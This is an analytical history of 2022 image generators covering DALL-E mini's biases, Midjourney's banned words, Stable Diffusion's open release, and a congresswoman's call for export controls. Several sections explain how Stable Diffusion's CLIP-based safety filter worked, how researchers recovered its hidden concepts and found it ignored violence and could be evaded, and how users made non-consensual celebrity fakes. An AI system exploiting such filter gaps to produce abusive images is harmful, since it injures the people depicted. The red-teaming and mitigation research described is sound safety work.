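In November 2022 Google announced the first public trial of Imagen, in AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental models. People would be able to use it only to design themed cities and small dancing monsters. Most people had to wait until February 2024, when Google's chatbot began to generate pictures from ordinary prompts. Within weeks Google paused the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. In 2025 Google opened a later version, Imagen 4, to developers generally, according to an announcement listed in the *'Google Imagen' directory*.

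### DALL-E mini spreads in June

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer in Texas, built DALL-E mini because OpenAI had described the first DALL-E in 2021 but had not published its code. He and a small team made the first version in July 2021 for a competition run by Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. Google therefore helped produce a public image generator about a year before it declined to release its own. Dayma told Rao, in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*, that entrants could use the organisers' computers. According to Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, training took three days on Google's chips, and the model was 27 times smaller than the original DALL-E.

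DALL-E mini converted each training picture into a short sequence of codes and learned to predict those codes from the caption, much as a language model predicts the next word. It did not use diffusion. For each prompt it made several pictures, and CLIP chose the nine that best matched the text. The short sequence lost a lot of detail, so faces came out smeared. In Science Focus' *Dall-E mini*, Dayma said that the model was about equally bad at everything, but that people notice a misplaced eye more than a misplaced branch.

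The poor quality of DALL-E mini's images limited the harm, because few people would mistake one for a photograph. But celebrities were recognisable enough for jokes, and Dayma thought this made the program popular. The Daily Dot traced the craze to a Twitter thread of 4 June 2022 that included frightening pictures of the Queen. Soon people were making about 50,000 images a day, according to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*. DALL-E 2's testers had made more in the spring, roughly 70,000 a day by OpenAI's figures, but anyone could use DALL-E mini and post the results.

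By early July, Dayma had renamed the program Craiyon at OpenAI's request, MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022) reported. Rao wrote that the aim was to avoid confusion with OpenAI's models. OpenAI had a reason beyond its trademark to want the change, since reporters were by then publishing racist pictures from a program with "DALL-E" in its name. Neither MPR News nor Rao says that the pictures prompted the request.

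### What users and reporters found

Some of the worst images came from prompts that asked for offensive content. Christian reported in *That AI Image Generator Is Spitting Out Some Awfully Racist Stuff* that slurs and white supremacist phrases produced burning crosses and Ku Klux Klan rallies. Prompts beginning with "racist caricature of" reliably produced hurtful stereotypes. Nylon mentioned a viral picture made with the prompt "gender reveal 9-11" in an article on the program's lack of guardrails.

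Harmless prompts also produced biased pictures. Tyler Berzin of Harvard Medical School typed "a gastroenterologist" and got only white men. Christian repeated the test with nearly the same result, and found that "nurse" gave only women. When Screenshot tried "CEO" and "lawyers" in mid-June, it got mostly white men. Christian and Screenshot both found that "smart girl" and "good person" produced light-skinned faces. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 262*, dated 11 June, covers the same kinds of stereotype.

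Christian suggested blocking obviously hurtful prompts. Such a filter could have stopped the first group of pictures fairly easily, but it could not have fixed the pictures of doctors and nurses. Fixing those would have required different training data or a change to the prompt like the one OpenAI seems to have made to DALL-E 2 in July.

When users left the prompt empty, DALL-E mini often drew women in saris. Dayma suggested to reporters that such pictures might be common in the training data, or that the model associated an empty prompt with very short captions. Michael Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, doubted the first explanation, according to Gizmodo, because training sets usually contain too few pictures of people who are not white. He suspected a language bias in how the data had been filtered. Because even the program's creator could only guess at the cause,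 such biases would have been hard to fix one at a time.

DALL-E mini was trained on two collections of captioned web pictures, Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M, and part of a set of Flickr photographs, not on LAION's datasets. Replacing LAION-400M would therefore probably not have removed the stereotypes that Google gave as a reason for withholding Imagen, even if it had reduced the pornography.

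### A warning, and conflicting accounts of a filter

Dayma and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a notice under the generator, which said that the program might "reinforce or exacerbate societal biases". The model card, which Dayma wrote with staff from Hugging Face and others, said that the program underrepresented people of colour and tended to show white people in positions of privilege over them. It also prohibited demeaning pictures, impersonation without consent, gore, and sexual content that viewers had not agreed to see. But Dayma could not enforce these rules through user accounts, as OpenAI did, because the program had none.

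Published accounts disagree about whether DALL-E mini had a filter. Science Focus wrote that it was "not filtered at all" and would accept any prompt, and the model card mentions "unfiltered data from the Internet". But according to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, the model was trained on public datasets from which sexual and violent pictures had been removed. Dayma told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that some earlier models by other people had returned NSFW pictures for innocent prompts. He said he had tried to prevent this and thought his efforts were working well.

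The most likely explanation is that the training data contained little pornography and the site accepted whatever people typed. This fits the press tests, in which prompts containing slurs produced images of Klan rallies but neither Christian nor Screenshot reported unwanted nudity. The model card recommends using software that detects violence or pornography to filter out problematic content, but it does not say that the developers had installed any.

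In his interviews that summer, Dayma did not mention adding a filter in response to the criticism. He told Al-Sibai that he had put a new model on hold to deal with overloaded servers. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Boris please read me*, one user asked for a button to report sensitive images, and another replied that people who disliked a picture could refresh the page.

Dayma also defended open access on principle, telling Rao that deepfakes, or convincing fakes of real people, are more dangerous when only a few people can make them. Ziv Epstein of the MIT Media Lab made a related argument to MPR News, that people who use such tools may become harder to fool. His argument is reasonable for misinformation, but it doesn't help someone shown in a degrading picture, since viewers can recognise it as a fake and still share it. James Betker, who had published a free program that imitates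 voices, had similar worries but drew the opposite conclusion. He told MPR News that the potential for misuse had taken away his motivation to develop it further.

DALL-E mini shows that public outcry doesn't always lead developers to add filters. The press criticised it within days of its becoming popular, and its developer, Dayma, responded mainly with documentation. The tool was free, so he had no paying customers to lose, and he had few people to build or run a filter.

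### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney was also a small company, but it had paying subscribers and ran its generator as a hosted service. When it opened its beta in July 2022, users typed prompts into Discord, and the pictures normally appeared in channels that other people could see. The rules barred adult content and gore. Moderators could act on what they saw in the channels, and having an audience may have discouraged some users from breaking the rules. Midjourney also refused prompts that contained certain words. According to Techdirt, its founder, David Holz, would not publish the full list, so users mostly discovered a banned word by typing it.

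In Discord messages that summer, Holz explained why Midjourney banned pictures of Xi Jinping. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported, after The Washington Post found the messages, that Xi was the only world leader on the banned list and that users could make pictures of Joe Biden or Vladimir Putin. "We just want to minimize drama," Holz wrote, adding that political satire was not acceptable in China and could endanger users there. The rule was not in place from the start, and according to Fox News, Holz said that abuse by users had triggered it.

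Holz's statement is an unusually plain admission that a developer restricted pictures to avoid trouble. He was worried about how people in China might suffer for a joke, and perhaps about losing them as users, rather than about complaints from the American press or public. The rule applied to everyone, so Americans could not use Midjourney to mock Xi either. Critics could fairly ask why protecting users in China required that, since blocking only requests from China would have been narrower. However, a picture made elsewhere could still have brought the service to the attention of the Chinese authorities.

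Other bans were crude enough to block harmless requests. According to The Intercept (2023), Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney refused to make one. Rockwell found more banned words and sent them to MIT Technology Review. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) listed nine: "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" and "vulva". Seven of these refer to women's bodies or pregnancy. Midjourney described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking and gory pictures. It sometimes temporarily locked out users who tried a banned word.

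Midjourney presumably banned the words because some people had used them to make such pictures, and because adding words to a list takes minutes. But the ban applied to everyone, including biology teachers. The reports date from early 2023, so the anatomical terms may not have been on the list when the beta opened.

Midjourney also banned the word "abortion." When The Intercept tried it in 2023, Midjourney warned that users who got around the filter could lose access to the service. DALL-E 2 refused a similar prompt with a vaguer message about its content policy. OpenAI's refusal followed its published policy, while Midjourney's users had no list of banned words to consult.

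A later restriction is a clearer case of public reaction leading to a filter. According to Techdirt, Midjourney blocked some depictions of arrests after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread in 2023. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that it blocked pictures of Biden and Trump in 2024, before the US election. Holz told users that he did not really care about political speech and that it was not what Midjourney was for.

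### What the wider public objected to

Most of the criticism of biased and offensive pictures came from journalists and researchers. Input reported that most DALL-E mini users were not much bothered by its biases and mainly wanted to see "cool stuff". That was a reporter's impression, and the people with the most reason to object may have stopped using the program.

A small Finnish survey gives some idea of the worries people raised unprompted. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey, which recruited visitors to a public science event at the University of Jyväskylä. A shorter account, *Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Visuri and colleagues, 2023), dates it to October 2022. Of the 35 people who completed the survey, 12 had used a text-to-image generator. DALL-E mini was the most popular, with seven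 users, compared with five for DALL-E 2 and two for Stable Diffusion.

The survey asked people to describe dangers to themselves and to society in their own words. Most saw no danger to themselves. Respondents most often mentioned faked pictures used for propaganda, false news and deepfakes. Many also expected artists to lose work, and many worried about copyright, both because developers had trained on pictures without permission and because users could copy a living artist's style. Only some mentioned offensive or abusive images, for instance those used for cyberbullying. A few worried that the pictures would show mainly white European bodies, a complaint reporters had also made about DALL-E mini.

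Oppenlaender and colleagues give no percentages for these concerns in their text, and with 35 respondents, a single answer would change any share by almost three percentage points. The sample was also far from typical, since 24 respondents were students and ten considered themselves artists. The artists probably raised the number who worried about artists' jobs. Many respondents mentioned only one danger, so someone who wrote about propaganda may have been just as worried about racist pictures. The order of the concerns is therefore more useful than exact shares would be.

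Misunderstanding may have added to the worry about copying, since someone who believes the program pastes together artists' work will naturally call it theft. Thirteen of the 35 thought a generator searched for existing pictures, and eleven thought it mixed or combined them. But artists who understand how generators work can also object to a company training on their pictures without asking.

Comments on TikTok suggest something similar. *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024) grouped comments about AI-generated paintings into topics by the words they used. Some commenters admired the pictures. The negative topics included refusing to accept them as art, finding them eerie or disappointing, and accusing their makers of stealing from human artists. Commenters were more negative about AI paintings than about human ones. The study looked only at paintings that people had chosen to post, on a platform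 that removes pornography and gore, so it was unlikely to find much anger about such images.

The filters of mid-2022 addressed these concerns poorly. OpenAI's limits on realistic faces partly addressed the fear of faked pictures, but Midjourney's list of banned words did not help illustrators whose work was already in the training data.

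## August and September 2022: Stable Diffusion is released and misused

Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August. OpenAI and Midjourney could refuse their users' prompts or close their accounts, but Stability AI could not do this to people who had downloaded its model. Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual pictures made with Stable Diffusion.

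The public version came with an output filter, so later misuse cannot be the reason it was added. But the researchers' version had no filter, and critics had complained about this before the public release.

### Twelve days from researchers to the public

Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the development of Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI supplied the computing power, 4,000 high-end Nvidia chips. The training images came from LAION-5B. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues noted in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the developers kept the NSFW images, though they could have used LAION's tags to exclude them. The developers trained the model on all 2.3 billion images with English captions, then refined it on smaller sets, including one of images chosen for beauty.

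Stability AI first tested Stable Diffusion as a hosted service. By 10 August, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. At the end of September, DALL-E 2's 1.5 million users were making only slightly more a day. Stability AI wrote that the test had given it "numerous insights" but did not say what they were.

Just over a thousand researchers then received Stable Diffusion's weights, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). They could not pass the weights on without the developers' consent. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, a change to the project's code, later replaced that rule with a public licence.

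Objections began during this stage. On 18 August ETCentric reported that the planned release was controversial because Stable Diffusion lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures and toxic content. It quoted the technology news site TechCrunch, which had warned that fake pictures of public figures opened "a large can of worms".

By then the weights may already have leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the public release. The entry is based on one TechCrunch article. ActuIA, a French trade publication, gives the same account, but it may have relied on TechCrunch too. A leak is plausible, since a thousand people had copies of the file, which was about four gigabytes. Any leak probably made little difference, since anyone could download the model the following week.

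Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, traced the output filter to a code change made three days before the public release. If the database's date is right, the change came two days after the pictures appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The timing fits a response to criticism or to the leak, but also a small team finishing its work late.

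Stability AI gave a different reason in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, writing that the filter removed pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". It credited its beta tests and the legal and ethics staff of Hugging Face, the company that hosted the weights, and did not mention the press. A filter with that purpose protects someone who asks for a beach scene and does not want a nude, but does nothing for a woman whose face a user has deliberately put on a naked body. Stability AI also told users that they could easily adjust the filter, which makes sense only if the filter's main purpose was to protect them.

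The public version of the model, 1.4, was the researchers' version, 1.3, with a little more training. OpenAI took almost six months to go from its first testers to open access, but Stability AI released the weights to everyone twelve days after giving them to researchers. That left outside researchers little time to find a serious fault and the developers almost none to fix it.

### What the licence forbade

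Users received the model under *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence from Rombach's research group, CompVis, modelled on "responsible AI licences" (RAIL). It allowed commercial use but prohibited certain other uses. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) mentioned bans on using the model to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against people or give medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on, or built a service with it, had to pass on the licence too.

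Other rules were in the model card, the document that describes a model and its limits. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* limited the model to research purposes, although the licence let people sell what they built with it. The same wording was in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-3*, the card for the researchers' version, and the developers apparently did not revise it for the public. They took the section on misuse from DALL-E mini's card and noted that it applied in the same way to Stable Diffusion. But Stable Diffusion could make convincing faces, which DALL-E mini could not, so the same rules now covered a much more dangerous program.

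Stability AI's rules for its own website, DreamStudio, were stricter than those for the downloadable model. According to The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt* (2022), DreamStudio banned all "NSFW, lewd, or sexual material", while the rules for the downloadable model barred sexual content only if the people who might see it had not consented. The Decoder did not mention that the rules copied from DALL-E mini also prohibited impersonating people without their consent, which would cover most fake nudes of celebrities. So the main weakness was enforcement. The copyright holders could in principle sue someone who broke the licence, but they would first have to identify an anonymous person using a home computer. The licence was more useful against companies, which are easier to identify.

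Some commentators thought the licence was enough. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* held that openness should come before privacy and tight control, but not before safety. It credited Stability AI with taking safety seriously because the company had worked on the licence with Hugging Face's ethics and legal teams. That work is fair evidence of the company's intentions, but the licence only made harmful pictures a breach of contract, while OpenAI's training-data filter made them harder to produce.

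### Mostaque's case for open release

Stability AI's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, defended the release in several interviews. In August he conceded that people use technology in horrible ways, but said he expected the benefits to "far outweigh any negativity". He added that people needed to get used to image generators because they were coming "one way or another". He called OpenAI's efforts to limit bias and harm "paternalistic" and said they showed that the company did not trust its users. He later told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that OpenAI's approach was "fundamentally wrong".

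The argument that image generators were inevitable is partly right, since Boris Dayma's small team had built an imitation of the first DALL-E within months and someone would surely have published a better one before long. But Mostaque helped decide when the technology would arrive, and inevitability does not explain why Stability AI had to publish in August or why the developers could not first have removed the pictures that LAION had already tagged.

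He also objected to a few rich organisations controlling it. "Nobody has any voting rights except our 75 employees," he told TechCrunch, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. He said no billionaires, big funds or governments controlled the company. Sifted reported that in October the company raised $101 million from investors including the large funds Lightspeed and Coatue, though they may not have received voting rights.

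One argument for releasing the model openly was that other people could build on it. Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that open releases let developers freely use and adapt a model for new applications. Within six days of the release, Willison had seen people write instructions for running Stable Diffusion on a Mac, build a free interface for it and demonstrate a Photoshop plug-in. One Reddit user drew a crude city under a dome in flat colours, added a prompt, and got two detailed paintings with the same composition. Willison had never managed to get an exact composition out of DALL-E. OpenAI might eventually have added some of these features, but its users had to wait for the company to do so.

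Willison was still uneasy about the release, mainly because the developers had trained the model on artists' work without their consent. He compared his choice to use it with his choice to eat meat.

Stability AI described the release as "democratizing image generation". A column in Taipei Times (2022) objected that making a product free does not make it democratic, because democracy depends on governance. Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. The columnist gave him some credit for that but noted that use of the model would now be largely unpoliced. Discord members who wanted the model were also poor representatives of the people it might depict, who had no say.

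### Celebrities on 4chan and Reddit

In the week of the release, TechCrunch reported that 4chan users were making pornographic fakes of celebrities with Stable Diffusion. ActuIA wrote that the users had started with the leaked version. If the leaked copy was the one given to researchers, it had no output filter.

Fans of the program had set up Reddit forums for NSFW pictures. Reddit banned three of them on 24 August, two days after the release. A notice on one banned forum cited the site's existing rule against non-consensual intimate media. Fake nudes of famous actresses and singers had been spreading, and were presumably the reason for the bans. Reddit left the general Stable Diffusion forum open, and Willison was still following it on 29 August.

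Reddit's ban was the first clear penalty for misusing the model. It reduced the audience for the pictures, but people could still make them at home and post them elsewhere. People also continued to make pornography with the model, and by November a community called Unstable Diffusion was prominent enough that Gupta (2022) devoted a column, *Unstable Diffusion*, to the ethical problems it raised.

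The reports show that some users made sexual fakes of celebrities almost immediately, but not how common these were among all the pictures people made, because nobody counted them. Mostaque's prediction that the benefits would far outweigh the harm could be right overall, but that would not comfort the women depicted in the fakes.

People who were not famous had reason to worry too. Denis Shiryaev, who ran the AI company neural.love, deliberately broke Stable Diffusion's rules to show that it could turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and he found it easy. A program called DeepNude had done the same in 2019. Its makers withdrew it after heavy criticism, which Stability AI could not have done with its model. Shiryaev expected another such scandal once the public understood that a single photograph was enough.

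Some services built on Stable Diffusion also seem to have dropped the filter. Lexica, a website for searching Stable Diffusion pictures, had recently started to generate its own. Schramowski and colleagues gave it prompts they knew the filter would block, and it produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. So people could get unfiltered pictures without editing the code themselves.

### September's reports, and Loab

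Press coverage grew in September. The Verge ran an article with a headline describing open access as the risk, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Anyone can use this AI art generator* reproduces its opening. In the article, Mostaque called the model "an alien technology that allows for superpowers". He said that people from three to ninety had used it to create for the first time, but acknowledged that others had made "amazingly hateful things". WIRED called Stable Diffusion "uncensored" in a headline on 21 September, and a week later The Washington Post published a long feature on the wonder and danger of image generators in general. Representative Anna Eshoo had sent her letter about Stable Diffusion before the Post's feature appeared.

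Hany Farid, who studies faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Discover's *Text-To-Image AI* that Stability AI, unlike Google and OpenAI, had released everything with "no guardrails". That is slightly unfair, because there was an output filter and a licence, but it is accurate about what a determined user could make.

In early September, a Twitter thread by the artist Steph Maj Swanson spread widely. It introduced Loab, a computer-generated woman with a ravaged face and red cheeks. Swanson had found her in April by giving prompts a negative weight, which steers the generator away from matching pictures. Swanson asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got a skyline logo with the meaningless lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". Asking for the opposite of that logo produced several pictures of Loab. When Swanson combined Loab's picture with others, Loab kept reappearing,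 and many of the results were violent and gory.

Loab became part of the public argument about Stable Diffusion, but she is not evidence about it, because Swanson found her four months before its release and declined to name the software. The thread was also partly a ghost story, as Swanson more or less admitted by saying Loab was not really haunted. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute in London thought such pictures reflected the limitations of image generators, and worried more about the legends that grew up around them. Others objected to treating a woman with what looked like a skin condition as a monster.

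A list of banned words would not have stopped the goriest pictures, because Swanson had not asked for blood. A filter that checked the finished pictures for gore could have stopped them.

### How the output filter judged a picture

Stable Diffusion's filter, which did not look for gore, relied on CLIP, the OpenAI model that LAION had used to match captions with pictures. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to pictures and texts with similar meanings. For example, the vector for the word "dog" is fairly close to the vectors for pictures of dogs.

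The developers had chosen 17 unwanted concepts and stored the vector for each one. When the generator finished a picture, the filter converted it into a vector and calculated its cosine similarity with each of the 17. This is a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts had its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black square instead of the picture.

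This example uses invented numbers and vectors of three numbers each, while CLIP's vectors have hundreds. Suppose the vector for "nudity" is (0, 3, 4) and its threshold is 0.50. All the vectors below have a length of 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25.

- A nude has the vector (0, 4, 3). The top of the fraction is 0×0 + 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and the filter blocks it.
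- A swimmer in a bathing suit has the vector (3, 4, 0). The similarity is 12/25 = 0.48, and the picture passes.
- A murder scene has the vector (5, 0, 0). The similarity is 0, so the picture passes however bloody it is.

The filter also had three "special care" concepts, and it lowered all 17 thresholds if a picture came close to one of them. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would block the swimmer. Rando and colleagues found that all three concepts described children, so the filter was stricter about possible nudity when a child seemed to be in the picture. This was sensible, but the developers had not documented it.

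### What the filter ignored

The filter's code was public, but the developers had published only the vectors for the 17 concepts, not the words behind them, so a company building an app with Stable Diffusion could not tell what the filter would block. Rando's team, from ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran long lists of words through CLIP and looked for vectors that matched. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two.

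All 17 concepts were about sex or nudity, so the filter did not cover violence, gore or other disturbing material. It let through every violent picture the researchers tried, including pictures of children. Its stricter treatment of pictures of children did not help, because it only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts. The filter also did not block realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI did not allow at the time. Rando and colleagues also found that users could evade the filter for the sexual pictures it was meant to catch.

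The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in swimming trunks, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they asked for Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the "NSFW" concept, perhaps because his name often appears alongside NSFW material on the web. The test was small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

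The developers hid the words to spare users from reading explicit terms. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason as valid but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. If companies had known that the filter ignored violence, they could have added their own check. After the paper came out, the researchers learned that LAION had already put a plain list of the concepts online, though nothing linked to it. That list had five special care concepts, while Stable Diffusion used three, and nobody explained the difference.

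The filter's narrow focus on sexual content is odd if it was a response to critics, who had complained about fake images of public figures and toxic content of all kinds. It would make sense if the developer was mainly worried about users getting nudes they hadn't asked for. It would also make sense if a team in a hurry used a list it already had, and the LAION list suggests that something like this happened.

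### A test with 4,703 real prompts

Rando and colleagues used a few examples to find gaps in the filter, but did not measure how often Stable Diffusion produced offensive pictures. Schramowski and colleagues measured this for the model without its filter. They wanted prompts that people had written, so they used Lexica, which stored prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. They searched it for 26 words and phrases about hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sex, shocking images and illegal activity, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and used two automatic classifiers to check them, one for inappropriate content in general and one for exposed genitals.

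The classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. The table gives the share for each category, first for the ordinary model and then for the strongest setting of a safer variant the researchers built.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safer variant, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking images | 52% | 13% |
| Violence | 43% | 14% |
| Hate | 40% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 7% |
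| Sexual content | 35% | 6% |
| Harassment | 34% | 9% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 6% |
| All prompts | 39% | 9% |

The 39% figure for offensive pictures applies only to prompts that the researchers chose because their pictures resembled unpleasant search terms. Most people's prompts to Stable Diffusion would produce a much smaller share. The researchers also estimated that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless pictures. If the classifiers missed no offensive pictures, the true share for these prompts was about 33%.

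An automatic tool for detecting abusive language rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its scores were only weakly related to how bad the pictures were. A list of banned words like Midjourney's would therefore have let most of these prompts through. Some users presumably wanted gruesome pictures and knew how to request them in inoffensive language, while others may have been surprised by what they got.

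Schramowski and colleagues also looked for the bias that Birhane and colleagues had found in LAION's earlier dataset. For each of 50 countries, they prompted Stable Diffusion 100 times with "body" and the name of the country or its people. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan more than 75% did. The training data had the same pattern. Of the 100 pictures in it closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. So Stable Diffusion had learned the association from its data. The auditors had warned in 2021 that such models would do this.

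### Steering away from offensive pictures

The safer variant, called Safe Latent Diffusion, did not block finished pictures. It changed them while the generator was making them, using the same basic idea as Swanson's negative weights. At each step, an ordinary generator estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate, using a text that lists unwanted things such as violence, nudity and cruelty. (The researchers based this list on content policies like OpenAI's.) It then steers away from them:

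new estimate = u + s × (p − u − g), where g = m × (c − u)

Here u is the estimate without a prompt, p is the estimate with the user's prompt, and c is the estimate with the unwanted list. s sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and m sets how strongly the method steers away from the list. As an invented example, one of the many numbers in an estimate might be 10 in u, 14 in p and 15 in c, with s = 2. Without the safety term g, the new estimate is 10 + 2×4 = 18. With m = 1, g is 5 and the estimate becomes 10 + 2×(4 − 5) = 8, so the picture moves in the other direction. Where the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted content, m is zero and the method changes nothing, which is meant to leave the harmless parts of the picture as they were.

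The researchers offered four strength settings, which cut the share of flagged pictures from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The weakest setting could remove splashes of blood but not serious injuries. The medium setting tended to put a nude in a bikini, and the stronger ones in a dress. At the strongest setting, most of the remaining flags were probably false alarms, since the classifiers would wrongly flag about 9% of pictures anyway. The second-strongest setting reduced the share of pictures for Japan that showed nudity from over 75% to 12%, close to the average of 9.25% for all 50 countries.

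The method did not seem to reduce picture quality much. People judged the safer picture at least as good as the ordinary one in about 63% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that people slightly preferred the safer pictures. A standard automatic measure of picture quality got somewhat worse as the setting got stronger.

Like the output filter, Safe Latent Diffusion could not prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone making fake nudes at home could leave it out. It was most useful for websites and apps that wanted to avoid offending their users.

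The two research teams disagreed about what developers should do instead. Rando and colleagues thought removing sensitive pictures before training was likely to prevent far more misuse than any output filter. Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all of them, because a model that had never learned what violence or nudity looks like could not be steered away from it. This second argument works only for hosted services, where users cannot switch the steering off. In November Stability AI released a new version trained without most of the sexual pictures.

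## September and October 2022: a member of Congress asks for controls and Stability AI delays a release

On 20 September 2022, four weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to act against the model. Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included part of Silicon Valley, had a leading role in Congress's AI Caucus. She wrote to Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, acting director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told users that her letter was one reason the next version was delayed.

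The date comes from Vote Smart, which archives politicians' public statements. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a critical reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, dates her appeal to 22 September. She may have sent the letter on the first date and announced it on the second, since she waited a week before announcing her next letter on AI.

### What Eshoo alleged

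Eshoo's central charge, in the text archived by Vote Smart, was that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. Lawyers use this phrase for harm that a company foresaw or that any sensible company in its place would have foreseen. Her best evidence was a message from Mostaque to users of Stable Diffusion's Discord server. He told anyone who wanted NSFW or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released", and said which graphics chips would work.

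Mostaque wrote this before the release, so he plainly expected people to make NSFW pictures. Eshoo read more into it, treating the advice about chips as directions for making illegal content. But most NSFW material is legal in the United States, and people need the same chips to generate a landscape. Mostaque may mainly have wanted to keep NSFW pictures off the company's own servers.

Eshoo was more certain of some allegations than of others, as her wording shows.

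| What Eshoo alleged | How she put it |
|---|---|
| Mostaque told users to make offensive pictures on their own computers | Quoted his message |
| People posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms | Stated as fact |
| 4chan threads shared generated pornography, some of it showing real people | Attributed to reports |
| People used the model for pictures that DALL-E 2 blocked, such as propaganda | "Reportedly" |
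| Stability AI released the model to help it raise money | Attributed to reporting |
| People made pornographic pictures of real children | "Plausible and probable" |

Eshoo's most serious allegation had the least evidence. She cited no case of anyone making sexual pictures of a real child, and no sign of the market that she thought such pictures had created. She argued that nobody could know how often it happened because people ran the model at home. That is true, and a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the abuse was likely. Her guess was still reasonable, because people had begun making sexual fakes of celebrities within days, and anyone who left out the output filter also lost its stricter treatment of pictures of children.

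She was wrong to say that the company had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse before the release. Later in the letter she acknowledged the licence and the output filter, and complained that users could easily get around the filter. That complaint was correct and would have been enough to support her argument.

Eshoo cited DALL-E 2 as evidence that a developer could do better. Its restrictions seem to have worked against the worst pictures. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that autumn that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to make something especially offensive. They had read Reddit posts by people who tried prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", got nothing, and often lost their accounts.

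OpenAI loosened its rules in the same month that Eshoo held it up as the example. It began to accept uploads of real faces and dropped its waiting list. But OpenAI could still reverse both decisions quickly. Eshoo was asking for that kind of control, which Stability AI had given up.

Her point about money was partly right. On 17 October, Stability AI (2022) announced an "oversubscribed" funding round of $101 million, meaning that investors had offered more than the company sought. This does not prove why the company released the model in August, because start-ups are nearly always looking for money. But it suggests that her public attack had not deterred these investors, though some of them may have committed before she wrote.

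### The request for export controls

Eshoo asked Sullivan and Nelson to use whatever powers they had, including export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The US applies these controls to many dual-use items, which have both ordinary and dangerous uses. Eshoo compared AI models with nuclear materials, which can produce electricity or weapons. She asked the officials to look into controlling unsafe models this way and to tell her office about any other powers that might apply.

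Export controls would have done little about the pictures she described, because someone in Ohio who makes a fake nude of a colleague exports nothing. US export rules also generally don't cover software that its owner has already made public. Stability AI was based in London, and by mid-October, by its own count, more than 200,000 developers around the world had already downloaded the model. Controls could only have mattered for versions the company had not yet published, though even the threat of controls might make a company hesitate to release those.

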